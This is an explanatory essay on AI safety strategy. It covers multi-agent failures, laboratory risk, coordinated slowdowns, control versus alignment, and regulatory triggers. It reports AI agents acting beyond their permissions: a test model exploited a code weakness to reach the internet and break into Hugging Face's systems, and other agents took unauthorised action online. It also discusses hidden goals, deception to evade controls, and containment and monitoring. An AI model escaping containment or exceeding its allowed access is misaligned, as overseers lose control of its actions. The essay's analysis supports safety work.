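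Separate agents don't have to do worse than a single agent, but someone has to find the right remedy for each setting. A lead agent helped with the AI budget but not with the group orders. When the ordering software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent's.

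Agents can also fail because they are too alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine identical agents that had to choose between two services without seeing one another's choices. One service had room for six jobs and the other for two. When the agents learned that the larger service was working again, sometimes all nine chose it and completed six jobs instead of the possible eight. If each agent had chosen at random, with an 81% chance of picking the larger service, they would have completed 7.3 jobs on average. An economy that ran on a few popular models might often have this problem.

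Putting one agent in charge helped in several of these experiments, but Paliskara and colleagues point out that a shared workspace may have no lead agent. A lead would also have broad authority over other agents, which Drexler's bounded services were meant to avoid. Rules built into shared software, like the block on early checkout, don't give any agent that authority.

### Danger inside the laboratory

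If general agents come first, the most serious danger could come before the economy changes, because causing a catastrophe takes much less labour than transforming an economy. If a laboratory ran 100,000 copies of an AGI day and night, they would work as many hours as about 420,000 full-time employees, or a quarter of 1% of the American workforce. Economists would struggle to see the effect in GDP, but that many expert hackers who never refused an order could threaten a government.

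Even if the laboratory never released the system, someone could steal it. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would get its abilities without paying to develop it. The laboratory's leaders could also misuse it, as Forethought fears. Or the system could be misaligned and act against the wishes of everyone at the laboratory.

OpenAI has already had a small version of the last problem, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, this happened during tests of the agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The incident was mainly the work of an internal research prototype, which no customer had used and which OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

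### Work that has to come before wide use

When services spread slowly, people can find many of their faults while the damage is still small. The developer of the first general agent might not be able to do this, because a serious failure could happen before release. The developer would need to align the system first and test it in private. The July incident began during a test, so the tests also need strong containment.

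Security has to come early too, since nobody can recall stolen weights. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

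Automated safety research matters most if AI is also speeding up its own development. If people still do 5% of the work of making AI more capable, at their old pace, and AI does the rest almost instantly, progress could be up to 20 times faster. If people had to do 20% of safety research because its results are harder to check, that research could be at most five times faster. Capabilities research would then speed up four times as much as safety research.

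Safety research would probably need more human checking than capabilities research. Developers can measure whether a new model scores better on a test, but a model with a hidden goal might behave perfectly whenever anyone tested it. AI can also be a poor judge of its own work. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Developers could prepare by finding out now which parts of safety research AI does reliably, and by designing checks that don't depend on AI judging its own work.

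A coordinated slowdown would give safety research time to catch up, and there were some precedents for one in 2026. OpenAI and then Anthropic temporarily paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after agents in testing environments took unauthorised action on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had expressed support.

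How long a slowdown can last depends largely on competitors. Amodei said in November that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and roughly a tenth to a quarter of the lead over China. Amodei warned in September that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk.

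David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, suspected that the companies wanted regulation that would favour them, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic's delay partly answered him, but it was short and involved only one company. Berkowitz noted in September that the companies still had to show that they agreed on what "slow" meant and what oversight they would accept. The most practical way to prepare for a longer slowdown is to settle those questions and decide how to verify compliance.

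These public warnings make a completely silent intelligence explosion less likely, because legislators and rival companies now know what to worry about, though they may not know what a particular laboratory has built.

### The two worlds compared

Convergence Analysis, a research group, argues that adoption is the wrong thing to look at if transformative AI takes the form of powerful general agents. Customers largely determine how fast a service spreads, but the speed of change caused by general agents might depend on the agents' own goals and abilities. People would then have much less time to respond.

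| | Transformation-first world | General-agent-first world |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning signs** | Workers' share of national income falls; AI makes more of the important decisions in firms and governments; failures spread between systems that passed their own tests | Agents do most of a laboratory's research without help; developers keep their best models in-house; agents escape from tests, while GDP still looks ordinary |
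| **Who can act** | Legislatures, regulators, courts, unions, voters, and the many firms that buy AI | A few developers, their security staff, outside evaluators, and governments that can inspect laboratories |
| **Time available** | Probably years or decades, because adoption takes time, though lost influence may be hard to win back | Possibly months, with any one developer's delay limited by its lead over rivals |
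| **Work that counts most** | Safety tests of whole groups of agents, clear responsibility for their joint results, support for people who lose work, and limits on concentrated power | Alignment and security before release, automated safety research with reliable checks, and terms for a slowdown that rivals can verify |

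## Dividing safety effort when the order is unknown

Safety researchers and their funders have to choose projects before anyone knows which milestone will come first. They have mostly arguments about priorities to guide them, and many of the numbers in those arguments are illustrative rather than measured.

### The case for concentrating on general agents

In a 2019 post on Thinking Complete, Ngo supposed that a superintelligent agent with unlimited goals has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and a collection of AI services has a 5% chance. Cutting the risk from agents by a tenth would remove 5 percentage points, while cutting the risk from services by nine tenths would remove 4.5. A little progress on agents would therefore be worth more than nearly solving the problem of services.

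Ngo added that the conclusion fails if the same effort achieves much more in research on services than in research on agents. With his numbers, a year's work on services would have to remove more than ten times as large a share of the risk as a year's work on agents. That is possible in a new field. If a thousand people already studied agents and only ten studied services, the next researcher might find easy problems in services and only hard ones in agents. Ngo was less confident in this claim than in the rest of his post.

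His argument doesn't depend much on the order of events. If services transformed society first, people might still face the risk from general agents later, though the earlier changes could have raised or lowered it. So someone who expects transformation to come first could still choose to work on the safety of agents.

Another argument concerns leverage, meaning how much a given amount of work improves the outcome. If general agents appear suddenly, few people will have prepared for them, so each person's work will matter more. Forethought accepts that neglect increases leverage but thinks other paths offer extra leverage too. It also doubts that people are well placed to help when everything happens at once.

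Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. These worlds differ in the date of automation rather than the order of the milestones, but the 2027 world is close to a general-agent-first world because governments and most industries would have adopted little AI by then. Forethought roughly estimates that, if AI doesn't take over, the future would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one, mainly because faster change makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

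Forethought thinks researchers who can start immediately might manage that. Funders probably couldn't, because new projects would have too little time to hire and train people. The value estimates are very uncertain, but the difference between researchers and funders would make sense even without them.

### Four reasons to work on whatever comes first

Forethought thinks sudden superintelligence gets too much attention, partly because it is easier to picture than a world that AI has already changed. It gives four reasons for putting more effort into early transformations.

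One argument for working on the first transformation first is that only people alive before it can shape it, whereas people who live through it can work on the next one. This is a good reason to work now on job losses or truthful AI tools, if those come first. But it assumes that people will still be able to act later. If a general agent escaped human control, there might be no later chance to correct the mistake. Some defences also take years to build, and Forethought accepts that work on later problems must sometimes start early.

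Nearer events should be easier to predict, but a plan that relies on one forecast of the next three years is still risky. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by a group that included Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, and Kokotajlo, who expects rapid change. They all forecast that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Six months after the essay was published, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. They may not have been thinking of mathematics, but a forecast that both camps shared was at least partly out of date within a year.

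Forethought's third reason is that AI may eventually do so much safety research that people's work today on later problems will hardly matter. This requires enough time between the arrival of AI that can do the research and the arrival of AI that makes it urgent. In its 2027 scenario, Forethought expects only limited time to use AGI's labour before superintelligence. Safety research may also be unusually hard to check, which would make it riskier to leave to AI than other work. People could reasonably postpone a question whose answer they will be able to verify, such as whether a piece of security software meets its specification. They have less reason to postpone finding out how to detect a hidden goal.

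The last reason is that people may be able to change the order by speeding up some technologies and slowing others. Forethought recommends this if the sudden path is fairly likely but not inevitable.

Slowing development has proved possible on a small scale. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. A delay of weeks could reverse the order only if the two milestones were already very close. Speeding up useful tools might do more, but a reader of Forethought's post on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a government might get the best strategic tools first and secretly use them to make its power permanent. The post's author agreed that access matters as well as design. Funders who want better decisions would therefore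 have to pay for wide access as well as the tools.

### Keeping capable AI from gaining power

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach depends less on which milestone comes first. Their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, distinguishes a system's capability, or how well it can solve specified tasks, from its power, or its ability to change its surroundings. Proving a theorem takes capability, while ordering materials, directing experiments and acting on the internet also take power, and people decide whether to grant that power.

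On this view, AI escapes human control in two steps. A capable system gains power, and then it uses that power against people's wishes. Alignment research tries to prevent the second step. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into preventing the first. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve actions without checking them or would lose out to a faster, less careful rival. They prefer methods from other kinds of engineering, such as giving an agent only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs. An agent that pays invoices, for example, might be able to pay only approved suppliers, with a day's delay on large sums.

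They also want governments to build resilience, which is society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They would counter AI-written scam emails with better filters and browsers, since a model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would be their defence against biological weapons. Such defences work whether the attacker uses a specialised program, a general agent or no AI at all.

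In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, so they don't rely on slow diffusion for protection against misuse. They also explain that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and many others to cooperate, whereas a single order can restrict a few AI companies.

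The most serious objection is that a capable enough system might take power that nobody gave it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that control without alignment suits only the early stage, when AI is close to human level. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its staff are spies. The essay also argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, although hospitals had been slow to adopt official AI tools.

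The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 supports this objection. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted in Fortune, OpenAI's model exploited an unknown weakness in the company's code to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not given it access to. The model's capability gave it power, so capability and power are less separate than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

They could fairly reply that OpenAI had designed the environment badly. Afterwards the company isolated its experiments so that one breach would not be enough to reach the internet, which is the sort of engineering they recommend. But designers would have to keep ahead of models that get better at finding weaknesses every few months. Control is most useful as a way to gain time and limit damage, and much less reassuring as the only defence against an agent that is better at security than the people containing it.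 In the joint essay, both camps agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people need controls that work without it, but they disagreed about whether such controls would still work for far more capable AI.

### When a rule should take effect

A law or company policy needs a trigger, the condition that brings its duties into force. A capability trigger depends on what a system can do, and an impact trigger depends on what has happened in the world. An impact trigger could miss a dangerous general agent that has not yet affected anyone, and a capability trigger based on general ability could miss specialised systems that do great harm.

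OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* mostly ties safeguards to how capable a model is. The company can't release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also protect against severe harm during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it could break into well-protected systems without human help.

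GPT-6 Astra triggered the rule before customers had access to the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out Critical capability, so it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. A trigger based on impact would not yet have been met. The precaution was expensive, though. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

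Capability triggers still require judgement. After the July incident, Wildeford argued that if the model's behaviour hadn't crossed the Critical line, OpenAI needed to explain how the line worked. Outside evaluators can help settle such disputes, but they don't test everything. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the safety report for GPT-5.5 listed them for biology and cybersecurity but not for AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's test for High self-improvement also refers to the model's impact on the company's own researchers, so it isn't purely a capability trigger. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

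California's SB 53, passed in 2025, combines the two kinds of trigger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for this law and for others in New York and the European Union. SB 53 covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. Computing power is a rough stand-in for capability, but officials can apply the rule without waiting for an accident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death or injury, so the reporting rule usually applies after harm has occurred. But the rule also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls, if that greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

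Neither trigger in SB 53 would cover a small program that guides drones or ranks people for surveillance, because it wouldn't be a general-purpose model of the required size. A trigger based on impact, regardless of size, could cover such a program. For example, a state might require an independent audit once AI decided more than a tenth of its welfare claims. The audit would apply equally to a cheap specialised program and a general agent, but by the time it was required, the system might already have wrongly refused thousands of people.

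A rule can take effect late if officials can reverse the harm, for instance by repaying those claimants. They can't recall a stolen model, so rules on theft or loss of control have to be triggered by capability. Neither kind of rule needs to mention AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think an announcement of AGI would give policymakers nothing to act on, but they want early warning of AI that can improve itself, which might arrive before or after AGI.

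### Measures that help in both worlds

A project that isn't the best choice in either world can still be the best choice overall. Suppose a funder can pay for one of three projects, with these invented effects on the risk of catastrophe:

| Project | Cut in risk if general agents come first | Cut in risk if transformation comes first | Average cut if general agents have a 30% chance of coming first |
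|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of general agents | 2 points | 0 | 0.6 points |
| Safety of groups of services | 0 | 1 point | 0.7 points |
| Reporting of AI incidents | 1.2 points | 0.8 points | 0.92 points |

Incident reporting is the best choice if she thinks the chance that general agents come first is between about 14% and 50%. If her estimate is outside that range, she should pay for the specialised project.

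Safety projects planned for one scenario are rarely useless in another. In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, one forum user expects work aimed at early AGI to be more useful if AGI comes late than work aimed at late AGI would be if it comes early. Forethought partly agrees, because researchers who train for early AGI can move to other problems if AGI takes longer. But some preparations for a slower future also need to start now, such as building a community of AI safety researchers in China.

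The joint essay and Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposals contain several measures that should help whichever milestone comes first.

| Measure | Why it helps if transformation comes first | Why it helps if general agents come first |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Regulators can spot a fault that many firms share | Outsiders can learn of a danger inside a laboratory |
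| Independent audits | Buyers can compare products they can't test themselves | Auditors may find dangerous abilities before release |
| Technical experts in government | Agencies can judge the AI used in schools, courts and hospitals | Officials can understand a laboratory's warning quickly |
| Limited access for AI, and no control of critical systems | An ordinary mistake does less damage | A misaligned agent has fewer ways to gain power |
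| Stronger defences for software, hospitals and power grids | Criminals with specialised tools find fewer weak targets | So does a stolen or escaped general model |
| Alignment research | Services are more likely to do what their users want | Agents are less likely to turn their abilities against people |

The first three mainly provide information, which is especially valuable when the order is unknown, because funders and governments can shift their effort as they learn which milestone will come first. The others reduce harm without anyone having to predict which system will cause it.

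Releasing powerful models openly doesn't belong on this list. It could prevent a few companies from controlling AI if transformation comes first, and would give defenders better tools, but it could also put a dangerous general agent beyond anyone's control. Conversely, licences that limit who may build advanced AI make laboratories easier to supervise, but they concentrate power and leave many firms dependent on the same few models, with the same weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor favour cautious support for openness for now, with a readiness to change course, though a government that later restricts releases can't take back models that people have already downloaded.
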